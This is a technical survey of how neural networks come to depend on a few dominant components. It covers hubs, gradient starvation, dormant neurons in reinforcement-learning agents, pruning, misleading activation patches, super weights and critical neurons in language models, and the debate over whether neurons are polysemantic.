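In a network of 100 neurons with an L1 penalty, Dixit and colleagues found that some neurons contributed strongly to many digits while most others contributed little. The strong contributors are *hubs*, dominant components that serve several tasks at once. In the unpenalised network, contributions were more even, and some neurons helped with one digit and harmed another.

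Weight penalties may be one reason hubs form. Suppose two tasks need the same feature, each with a strength of 1. Under an L2 penalty, two separate neurons have a minimum total penalty of 2. A single neuron can serve both tasks with one incoming weight a and an outgoing weight of 1/a for each task. Its penalty is (a² + 2/a²)/2, which has a minimum of √2, or about 1.41. With ten tasks, the minimum is about 3.16 for a shared neuron and 10 for separate neurons. An L1 penalty gives the same proportional reduction. Both penalties therefore favour hubs wherever tasks can use the same feature, such as a loop that appears in several digits.

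Hubs can also form without any penalty, because a shared component receives gradients from every task. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied a network with seven groups of inputs, seven groups of outputs and a shared middle layer. Each input group was trained with only four of the output groups, which gave 28 routes. The weights of each input or output group were used in four of these routes, while the shared weights were used in all 28, learned faster and ended up √7 (about 2.6) times as large. The trained network also handled the 21 routes it had not been trained on.

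This theory is exact only for gated linear networks, in which the researcher specifies in advance which paths are active for each input. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to ReLU networks that learn several tasks.

### Gradient starvation

Learning stops when the error is gone, even if the network could still learn something useful. This is more likely in classifiers because they usually train on *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. With two possible answers, if the right one leads by m logits, the gradient with respect to that lead has size 1/(1 + e^m), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. This is 0.5 when the answers are level and 0.018 when the right one leads by 4. Once one feature gives the right answer a large lead on an example, that example therefore contributes almost nothing to learning any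 other feature.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for a version of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a general definition, under which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They illustrate the danger by imagining a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can reach zero error by learning to follow the arrows, and then no gradient remains to teach it chess.

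The effect appeared in a task where colour replaced the arrow. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour of the digit matched the correct label 80% to 90% of the time in training, but 10% of the time in the test. A network trained normally on the coloured images reached 23.7% accuracy in the test, below the 50% expected from random guessing, while a network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.

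Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, which keeps the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. Accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network still responded to colour, but it had learned the shapes too. They chose the settings with access to the test data, so the figure is optimistic.

A second task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network classified 94.6% of all test images correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men. A variant of the logit penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and reduced overall accuracy to 91.6%.

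The theorem behind this work covers a much simpler case, with two classes, two weakly coupled features of unequal strength and a *linearised* network, which approximates a very wide network whose weights hardly move during training. Training such a network makes no neuron much stronger relative to the others. The theorem therefore concerns which features a network learns, and a single feature can still be spread over hundreds of neurons. Starvation concentrates behaviour in a few components only if few components carry the dominant feature.

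### Learning in steps

When features reduce different parts of the error, the network still learns the slower ones, but later. Saxe and colleagues showed that in a linear network with one hidden layer, the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between input and output. Each pattern's learned strength stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off, so the total error falls in steps. A tanh network trained on the same task behaved similarly, though they warned that this probably depends on the task.

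Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, connect these steps to the number of components in use. A *saddle* is a point where the gradient is zero although the error can still fall in some directions. Training slows near a saddle, then moves away from it, and the error drops as training approaches the next one. They prove that every zero-gradient point of a narrow network also exists in any wider network of the same design. In the cases they analyse, the network starts a step behaving like a narrower network and ends it behaving like one with one or a few more units (neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads).

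An extra effective unit may be a single component or be spread over many. In a linear network, all the neurons first align with the strongest pattern, so the first effective unit can be spread over the whole layer. Linear self-attention uses simplified attention heads, whose query, key and value weights multiply one another. There, the head with the largest starting weights grows to full size while the others are still tiny. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.02 and 0.01, the first reaches 1 at time 49, when the second is still just below 0.02.

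Only weights that belong to a single component count towards L in the path race. A neuron in an ordinary deep network shares the earlier and later layers with its neighbours, so only its incoming and outgoing weights count, and L is 2. For a linear attention head, L is 3. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the same rule predicts what happens inside deep networks, and their simulations are consistent with this. If they are right, random differences at the start of training should make the division of work more uneven among attention heads than among neurons.

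Stepwise learning depends on the starting conditions. Larger initial weights shorten the plateaus, and networks with large random weights generally don't learn in steps. Adding heads also shortens the plateaus in linear self-attention, because the best starting values are then closer together. Tanh networks probably don't follow the stepwise pattern in general.

The analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that one pattern dominates the weights of the deeper layers along the best direction for the first escape from near-zero weights. In layer ℓ, this pattern is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, which is a factor of 2 in layer 16. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that nobody has proved that deeper networks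 move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

Experiments on real data give looser support. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that image networks pick up differences between class averages before more complex statistics, and that early in training, language models form a small subnetwork that predicts each word from the one before. It also raises the possibility that networks instead learn the most frequent patterns first, and that these may happen to be simple in natural data.

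### Forces that spread the work out

All the versions of the race above assume very small training steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that larger steps can reverse the result. The outcome depends on the *sharpness* of a solution, which measures how strongly the error curves upwards around it. If the sharpness is S and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by 1 − ηS. When S exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle at that solution.

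For paths that add up to the right output, Kim and Lee derive a sharpness of L times the sum of w^(2−2/L) over all paths, where w is a path's strength. With L = 3, a single path of strength 1 has a sharpness of 3, while two paths of strength 0.5 have a sharpness of 2.38. A learning rate of 0.7 allows a sharpness of at most 2.86, which rules out the single path but not the equal split. With L = 2, the sharpness is the same however the strength is divided, so a large learning rate doesn't favour one division over another.

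In their simulations, one path first grew stronger than the other, as expected from the race. Once the solution became too sharp, the error began to oscillate and strength shifted to the other path until training was stable again. The same happened in a small tanh network with two paths. The proofs cover only linear networks, but large steps are common in practice, so the ratios in the table above probably overstate the concentration that ordinary training would produce. Kim and Lee leave open how this effect interacts with the formation of small subnetworks that account for most of a network's behaviour.

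*Dropout* spreads work more directly. It switches off components at random during training, so a network that depends on a single component often fails. Suppose training drops each path half of the time and doubles the strength of those that remain. The expected squared error is then the ordinary squared error plus the sum of the squared strengths. One path of strength 1 adds 1, but splitting that strength equally between two paths adds 0.5, and between ten adds 0.1. Dropout on whole paths is an L2 penalty on their strengths, which favours an even split, whereas weight decay is an L1 penalty. But spreading a feature over more components doesn't make the network learn more features. In a toy task with 500 hidden neurons, Pezeshki and colleagues found that neither dropout nor weight decay eliminated gradient starvation.

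In models with experts, training can also concentrate the work in a few of them, because an expert that receives more words gets more training, improves, and then attracts still more words from the router. Designers often add a *load-balancing* penalty to counter this. A common version multiplies each expert's share of the words by the average probability that the router gives it, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. With eight experts, the penalty is 1 if all receive equal shares and 8 if one receives everything. The penalty evens out how many words each expert receives, but one expert can still matter far more than another that handles just as many. Dixit and colleagues found a dominant expert in the language model Mixtral.

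## How the remaining components lose importance

The path race leaves the losing paths weak but still working. Many other components seem to contribute nothing, because switching one off makes no visible difference. Why it makes no difference matters for *pruning* a network (permanently removing components) or editing it.

### Silent, ignored, duplicated and rarely needed neurons

The noughts-and-crosses network can illustrate four cases.

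- **Silent:** a new neuron has weights of 1 on squares 1 and 2 and a bias of −3. Its total never exceeds −1, so it always outputs 0.
- **Active but ignored:** a neuron outputs 1 whenever the player holds the centre, but all its outgoing weights are zero.
- **Duplicated:** two copies of the win neuron each have a weight of 1.5 to square 3, so together they do what the original did.
- **Rarely needed:** the original win neuron matters only when the player holds both squares 1 and 2.

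| Neuron | Pruning | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Safe while it stays silent | Changing its outgoing weights does nothing; forcing it to be active adds a new influence |
| Active but ignored | Safe | Changing its activation does nothing; new outgoing weights add a new influence |
| Duplicated | Safe if the other copy takes over its outgoing weights | Editing one copy changes only part of the shared effect |
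| Rarely needed | Looks safe in most tests, then fails in the rare case | Side effects can escape ordinary tests |

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes prunable neurons, whose removal leaves the network's answers almost unchanged, from redundant neurons, whose activity is a weighted sum of other neurons' activity. A redundant neuron is not always prunable. If we remove one copy of the win neuron, the logit of square 3 falls from 3 to 1.5, below the blocking move's logit of 2, and the network misses the win. If the two copies instead had outgoing weights of 10 and −7, the weights would still add up to 3, but removing one copy would change the logit by 10 or 7 instead of 1.5.

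Casper and colleagues also found that the starting weights influence which kind appears. When they trained image classifiers of several widths from small random weights, the wider networks tolerated random ablations better. With larger starting weights, the extra neurons mostly duplicated one another. Accuracy held up in both cases.

Ordinary training cannot separate components that are exact duplicates, because they produce the same output and receive the same gradient. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) proves this for gradient descent and several of its variants. In the paper's simple networks, adding noise 1% as large as the gradient for a single step was enough to make the copies start to diverge. Dropout also separated them.

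Rarely needed neurons are the most dangerous to misjudge. If a neuron matters in one position out of 1,000, a test on 500 random positions has a 61% chance of missing it. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) avoids this problem in small games by using a program that checks every state the player can reach and calculates exact probabilities. In a game called Avoidance, cutting the connections from one input lowered the probability of avoiding collisions from 0.68 to 0.25. In a taxi game, cutting the connections from the input for the passenger's horizontal position left the probability of completing two jobs at 1. These tests removed inputs rather than neurons inside the network, and chess has far too many states for this method.

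### Dormant neurons in Atari agents

The best-studied silent neurons are in agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, which learn from the rewards they collect while playing. A standard example is DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the future reward from each possible action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron a score:

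s = (the neuron's mean absolute activation) / (the average of this quantity over its layer)

A neuron is *dormant* if its score is at or below a threshold τ. For example, if a layer has four neurons with mean activations of 3.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the layer average is 1, so each neuron's score equals its mean activation. Two of the four are dormant at τ = 0 or 0.025, and three are dormant at τ = 0.1. Sokar and colleagues used all three thresholds, so shares of dormant neurons are comparable only at the same τ.

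Because the score is relative to the layer average, a neuron can become dormant even if its own activation stays the same. If the first neuron's activation rises from 3.9 to 39, the layer average rises to about 9.8 and the second neuron's score falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This may partly explain why dormant neurons tended to occur alongside over-active ones in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Value Factorization*.

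A rarely needed neuron can also get the same score as a silent one. Sokar and colleagues calculated the score from 64 game states at a time, and a neuron that responds to one state in 100 has a 53% chance of staying silent in all 64. But they found about the same share of dormant neurons with samples of 32 to 1,024 states, so rarely needed neurons are probably a small minority of those counted as dormant.

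In DQN agents, the share of neurons with a score of zero rose steadily during training. It rose further when the agent made more training updates per step of play. Most dormant neurons stayed dormant, and removing them during training didn't lower the agent's game scores.

A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every input rarely recovers, partly because it passes no gradient back to its incoming weights. Other causes seem to contribute, since the number of dormant neurons fell only slightly when Sokar and colleagues tried leaky ReLU, which lets through a small fraction of a negative total and therefore some gradient.

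### Moving targets

DQN learns partly from its own estimates. Its training target for an action is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, multiplied by a discount such as 0.99. If the reward is 1 and the next state's estimate is 10, the target is 10.9. If that estimate later rises to 20, the target for the same action in the same state becomes 20.8.

Sokar and colleagues tested whether such changes make neurons dormant. They trained an image classifier on 10,000 photographs, once with fixed labels and once with labels reshuffled every 20 passes through the data. The share of dormant neurons fell with fixed labels but rose with reshuffled ones, jumping at each reshuffle.

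The agent's own play also changes the states it sees, so the next experiment used a fixed collection of recorded games for training. The dormant share still rose, but it fell when fixed random targets replaced the moving ones. Together, these experiments are good evidence that changing targets contribute to dormancy and that changing inputs are not necessary for it.

It is less certain how much moving targets harm later learning. In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) describe an opposing argument that a network can, in theory, adapt to new labels by changing only its output layer, whereas new inputs may require it to relearn its internal features.

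### Resetting dormant neurons

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, *ReDo*, checks for dormant neurons at regular intervals, typically every 1,000 training steps in the Atari agents. It gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The neuron can then learn again, and if its output was zero before the reset, the network's output doesn't change.

On 17 Atari games, with four times the usual number of updates per step of play, DQN with ReDo scored higher than DQN alone, with weight decay, or with periodic resets of a whole layer. With the extra updates, DQN with ReDo did almost as well after 2.5 million game frames as it did after 10 million at the usual rate. In Demon Attack, the effective number of independent patterns in the last hidden layer rose from 449 to 471.

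The benefit was less clear when Sokar and colleagues trained simulated robots with a different algorithm. ReDo brought no gain with full-width networks. When they halved the width of the network that controls a four-legged robot, the average return was 3,964 without ReDo and 4,472 with it. At a quarter of the width, the figures were 2,016 and 2,115. Both gains are smaller than the margins of error.

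The choice of neurons mattered a great deal. When Sokar and colleagues reset random neurons or the most active ones instead, performance collapsed.

### Whether dormancy is a cause or a symptom

Dormancy often accompanies a *loss of plasticity*, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things than a freshly initialised one. Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN network with many dormant neurons to imitate a stronger agent. The network's performance got worse as training went on, while a new network kept improving. The old network differed from the new one in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dormancy.

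*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) argues that dead neurons are one cause of plasticity loss, because methods that keep neurons alive reduce it. But it also reports that weights grow and activations become less varied at the same time. Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormancy causes the loss or only accompanies it. They also find that general regularisation techniques often work better than methods designed to preserve plasticity.

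More recent results haven't settled whether dormant neurons cause plasticity loss. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) followed agents through 400 million steps of a simulated walking task. With an ordinary optimiser, the share of dormant neurons rose faster after about 200 to 300 million steps, just as returns began to fall. Resets based on a running estimate of each neuron's usefulness kept the share nearly flat. However, resets also replace old weights and add randomness, so their success doesn't prove that dormancy caused the decline. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown.

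For pruning and editing, the uncertainty matters less. A neuron that stays at zero contributes nothing to the current output, whatever made it dormant.

### Why activity can be misleading

In newer networks, low activity is a poor test of whether a neuron can still learn. For example, a tanh neuron's output always lies between −1 and 1. It outputs 0.999 when its total input is 4, and almost the same when it is 5. Its activity is high, but the slope at 4 is only 0.001, so hardly any gradient reaches its incoming weights. If its total input always stays in this range, the neuron acts as a constant. Mean ablation would then change nothing, although zero ablation might change a lot.

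*Measure gradients, not activations!* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces activity in the dormancy score with the size of the gradient that reaches the neuron. This measure, GraMa, also detects active neurons whose output has no effect on the error, because the gradient that reaches them is zero.

They prove that in plain ReLU networks a neuron with an activity score of zero also has a gradient score of zero. In these networks, resets based on either measure worked about equally well. The two measures differed in networks with parallel branches, normalisation layers (which rescale activations) or other activation functions. In a network that controls a simulated dog, ReDo, which selects neurons by activity, missed many neurons with small gradients and reset others with large ones. Pruning the neurons that GraMa identified by gradient did less damage than pruning those with low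 activity. Resetting the neurons GraMa identified improved returns in all four control tasks shown for this network. They did not test Atari games.

A neuron that has stopped learning can still be important. In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents in games such as StarCraft and found neurons with large weights but very small gradients relative to those weights. Resetting neurons selected by activity or gradient didn't solve the problem. Their method instead keeps a frozen copy of the old neuron to preserve what it has learned. It then adds a new trainable neuron and a frozen neuron that initially cancels the new one's output, so the team's play is unchanged at first but the network can learn again.

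This is a reason to be cautious about all reset methods. *PRIME* (2026) describes ReSiN, which resets a neuron only if both its activity and its gradient are low. That is safer than using one signal, but neither signal measures how removing the neuron affects the agent's play.

### Pruned agents that play better

Game agents can also do without most of their individual weights. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (*In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, 2024) gradually removed the smallest weights between 20% and 80% of the way through training. In DQN networks three times as wide as usual, removing 90% or 95% of the weights improved Atari scores by 33%. Removing 99% left the scores about the same.

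The wider pruned networks scored up to about 60% higher than the original normal-width networks with DQN, and up to about 50% higher with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The final networks are larger than the percentage of weights kept suggests. Tripling the width of two neighbouring layers multiplies the weights between them by nine, so keeping 5% of those weights leaves 45% as many as in the normal-width network.

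The gains also depended on the network and the amount of data. They appeared in a 15-layer network, but the smaller network originally used in DQN benefited little. With only 100,000 steps of play, pruning brought no gain.

The remaining weights had time to adapt as pruning removed the others, so the results don't mean that someone could delete 95% of a finished agent's weights without harm. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also reset the surviving weights to their starting values and trained that small network alone, and it did worse than the unpruned network. Weights that the final agent doesn't need may therefore have helped it earlier in training.

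In the four games examined more closely, pruning lowered the share of dormant neurons, so it did more than remove neurons that were already dormant.

### What happens when an edit wakes a silent component

Changing the outgoing weights of a silent neuron has no effect, because those weights multiply zero, but adding to its output has an effect that may never have been tested during training. If the silent neuron in the noughts-and-crosses network had a weight of 2 to square 7, adding 1 to its output would favour that square in every position, just as steering the block neuron favoured square 6.

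An edit can accidentally activate an inactive component, even when the edit appears to work perfectly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden neurons have activations of x, 0 and x, and outgoing weights of 0, 2 and 1. Only neuron 3 affects the output, because neuron 1 has an outgoing weight of 0 and neuron 2 is inactive.

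Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 3. The researcher patches only the sum of neurons 1 and 2, which is 1 in the current run and 3 when the input is 3, and spreads the difference of 2 equally between them. The activations change from 1, 0 and 1 to 2, 1 and 1, and the output becomes 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, as intended. The patch used the difference in neuron 1, which the output ignores, to activate neuron 2, which was silent, so it only seems to show where the network stores its input.

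Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2-small, on sentences that the model should complete with the right name. Replacing the whole output of the neurons in one feed-forward block increased the right name's lead over the wrong one by 8%. Patching those neurons along a single direction that an optimiser had chosen cut the lead by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Most of the reduction had therefore depended on combining an ignored direction with a nearly dormant one.

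They also show that a simple weight edit can change a fact in a language model in this way, even if the edited layer doesn't store the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the editor found the component the model normally uses. Checking that the edited activations have a normal size is not enough either, because such a patch can be no larger than the natural difference between the two inputs (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026).

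ReDo resets idle neurons with outgoing weights of zero, so they don't affect the network's output until further training changes those weights. When Sokar and colleagues used random outgoing weights instead, scores fell in their tests on five Atari games because the new weights immediately changed the output. An editor can use idle neurons more safely by also starting with zeros, and by including unrelated positions in the training so that the neurons' new influence doesn't spread to them.

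## Weights, neurons and experts that whole language models depend on

Some language models depend so heavily on a single weight, or on a handful of neurons or experts, that they can't write a sensible sentence without them.

### One weight in seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found such a weight in Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and named it the *super weight*. It is in the third layer's feed-forward block, in the *down projection*, the table of weights through which the block's neurons write to the residual stream. The table has one weight for each pairing of a neuron with an entry in the stream's list of numbers, and the super weight connects neuron 7003 to entry 3968.

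The block multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight to entry 3968 and adds the sum of these products to that entry. Most of the products are small and partly cancel. But at one place in the text, neuron 7003 has an unusually large activation, and its weight to entry 3968 is also large. If the activation were 400 and the weight 2, their product would be 800, and all the other products together would hardly change the total.

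Yu and colleagues call the resulting huge number a *super activation*. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the number stays there unless one of them cancels it. In Llama-7B, it keeps the same size, entry and position in the text, whatever the prompt. Setting the super weight to zero shrinks the super activation by 75%.

Removing the weight also shifts the model's predictions towards very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

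The usual measure of such damage is *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tests | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 7.1 | 5.7 |
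| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 764 | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, super activation restored | 50.1% | 476 | 721 |

Perplexity rose 108-fold on web text and 214-fold on Wikipedia, which is less than the three orders of magnitude in the paper's abstract but still a very large effect for one weight in seven billion. Accuracy varied more across tests than the average suggests. On a test that asks for the missing last word of a passage, it fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. The damaged model still scored above chance on five of the six multiple-choice tests, so it had lost more of its ability to produce the right word than of its ability to recognise a right answer.

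In the last row of the table, restoring the super activation by hand recovers a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way. The true share may be lower, because two of the seven restored scores equal the intact model's to the second decimal, which is odd for a model whose perplexity is still in the hundreds. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%.

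### Finding a super weight in one pass

Because of this mechanism, searching for super weights takes little compute. The researcher runs the model once on any prompt and records, for each layer, the largest number entering the down projection and the largest number leaving it. A layer where both spike probably contains a super weight, which the researcher can locate by using the input spike to identify the neuron and the output spike to identify the entry. The researcher then sets that weight to zero and repeats the search until the spikes are mostly gone.

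Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they list, nearly all in early layers. Super weights in the same model tend to feed the same few entries of its hidden state. All four in OLMo-7B feed entry 269, and the six in Phi-3-mini connect two neurons to three entries. In the two cases that Yu and colleagues checked, the super weights were in the same positions after further training to follow instructions.

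### Neurons that fail together

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for small groups of units instead of single weights. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed on average. Starting with the top-ranked unit, they set units to zero cumulatively, one at a time, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. They ran this search on 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

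Three to ten units were enough in 15 of the models, and the other six needed 11 to 45. Most of these "critical neurons" are outputs of a down projection near the start or end of the network. In this report's terms, they are entries in what a block adds to the residual stream, as a super activation is, rather than neurons in the narrow sense.

What stands out is how suddenly the models fail. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 74% with one critical unit off, 46% with two and 0.0005% with three. Qin and colleagues also tested every combination of the four critical units in two small Llama models:

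| Units set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B: perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

This is the same problem as with neurons A and B, but with four neurons instead of two. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would have ranked all four near the bottom.

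The size of the collapse varies widely between models. In Gemma-7B, removing three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. A model that gave every word in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, which is about 256,000 for Gemma. The damaged model therefore does far worse than uniform guessing, because it assigns high probability to the wrong words. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 45 units raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101, which passes the tenfold threshold but is a milder effect than that of removing Llama-7B's super weight.

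Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks after the removal. One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, offers four answers per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. A zero there means that the models stopped giving usable answers, so it doesn't show how much knowledge they retained.

Several checks support the main result. The search found the same units when Qin and colleagues changed the text or its language, provided the text was longer than ten tokens, and the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. Removing up to 1,000 units chosen by the size of their activation or gradient did far less harm than removing the units the search found. However, all the removals set units to zero, which disrupts a unit whose value is normally very large more than the other usual replacements do.

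### Dominant experts

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such dependence can also occur in mixture-of-experts models, even though their router spreads words over many alternative blocks. Removing three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts made it produce repetitive, uninformative text. The down projections of these *super experts* produce extreme outputs, much as super weights do in Llama-7B. The paper attributes the collapse to the loss of *attention sinks*, which are places in the text (usually the first word) to which many attention heads direct much of their attention regardless of content.

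Mixtral, which has eight experts in each of its 32 layers, shows a milder form of this dependence. Dixit and colleagues measured how much each expert contributed to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert in the second layer contributed the most to all three. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference.

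They then used the arithmetic ranking to remove experts while the model solved school maths problems, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the single lowest-ranked expert slightly improved the score. Removing the lowest 70, more than a quarter of the total, lowered it by 14%, about as much as removing one high-ranked expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. Mixtral's dominant expert resembles a super expert in its early position and general use, but the model still works without it.

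### Models that survive

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a blog post for the company Ceramic.ai. Wesel adapted Yu and colleagues' search to open mixture-of-experts models by recording each expert separately. A weight counted as a candidate if the numbers entering and leaving its down projection both exceeded 50. Wesel set the candidates to zero, read samples of the output and tested the models on 570 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Every model had candidates, but only Qwen3 lost the ability to write coherent text. The three weights responsible were in the same three experts that the super-expert research had identified.

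Even Qwen3 stayed above chance on the multiple-choice questions. Wesel scored these by comparing the model's probabilities for the four answer letters, so the model didn't have to write anything. Llama-7B showed the same gap between recognising an answer and producing one.

The result is weaker evidence about the surviving models than the blog's title implies. Wesel took the candidates from a single prompt, and some of the spikes disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts, so some candidates were probably false. Other spikes remained after the removals, which suggests they had a different source. Wesel also did not remove whole experts from the surviving models. These models may still have a fatal weight that this search method missed.

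Wesel attributes the difference between Qwen3 and the other models to the load-balancing penalty. Qwen3 applies it across a whole training batch, which lets experts specialise more, while the other models apply it to each small part of a batch. Wesel did not test this explanation, which would require training large models both ways.

### Circuits that carry one behaviour

Mixtral also contains experts whose importance depends on the task. In its first six layers, the experts that mattered for one task tended to matter for all of them. In later layers, the important experts were similar for addition and multiplication, and for French and German, but differed between arithmetic and language. An editor who wants to change one behaviour needs task-specific components like these later experts.

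In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B for a *circuit*, a small set of components and the connections between them that accounts for a behaviour. The behaviour was choosing the verb form that fits a subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars *have*". They ranked the neurons by multiplying the change in each neuron's activation when the subject changes between singular and plural by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects the verb's logit. They then kept the top neurons and set all others to their average activation.

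Two scores measure the result. *Faithfulness* is the share of the correct verb's lead that survives when only the circuit works normally. *Completeness* is the share that survives when everything except the circuit works normally, so a complete circuit scores close to 0. For example, if the correct verb leads by 4 logits in the intact model and by 0 with all neurons averaged, a circuit that gives a lead of 3.6 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.9. If removing that circuit leaves a lead of 0.2, its completeness is 0.05.

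About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons brought both scores close to their ideal values. The behaviour is therefore highly concentrated, though this count leaves out the contribution of the attention heads, which kept working normally. Circuits built from the outputs of the down projection, where Qin and colleagues found most of their critical neurons, had to be about 100 times as large. Each output mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons, so it is a poor unit for isolating one behaviour.

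In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's first answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

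They then took one neuron from the "say a capital" group and varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 such questions. In most cases this was enough to switch the first answer from the capital to the state. An editor wants this kind of control, but the questions all concern capitals, so the experiment measures efficacy and some generalization and provides little evidence about locality.

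### Whether a neuron has one job

How local a behaviour is depends partly on whether individual neurons combine unrelated functions. Most researchers have assumed that they do. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes this mixing, called *polysemanticity*, as widespread in language models. Polysemanticity was one reason Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express a small transformer's activations as a larger set of more readable features.

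In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the apparent mixing of unrelated concepts in single neurons is mostly an illusion. A well-known neuron in an early image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his new reading, reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, both contain a pointed V shape, and the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

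Cammarata applied the same approach to language models. Neurons in many recent models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or *poles*, separately. In Qwen3-32B, a preliminary audit classified about 90% of poles as having one main job, 7% as having two related jobs and 2% to 4% as unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, the figure was about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In an earlier project, in 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

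The 70% figure has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, so the main dispute is over what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the work important but warns against reading it as a like-for-like increase from 1.7% to 90%. The Dallas experiment gives Cammarata some support, because steering small groups of neurons mostly had the effects their descriptions suggested. But Arora and colleagues picked those neurons for their meaningful descriptions, so the sample is not representative.

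A neuron that detects only one feature can still affect many behaviours. If the image neuron detects only pointed V shapes, turning it down to change how the network recognises cats would also affect how it recognises cars and foxes. Knowing what a neuron detects therefore helps an editor predict side effects, but doesn't prevent them.

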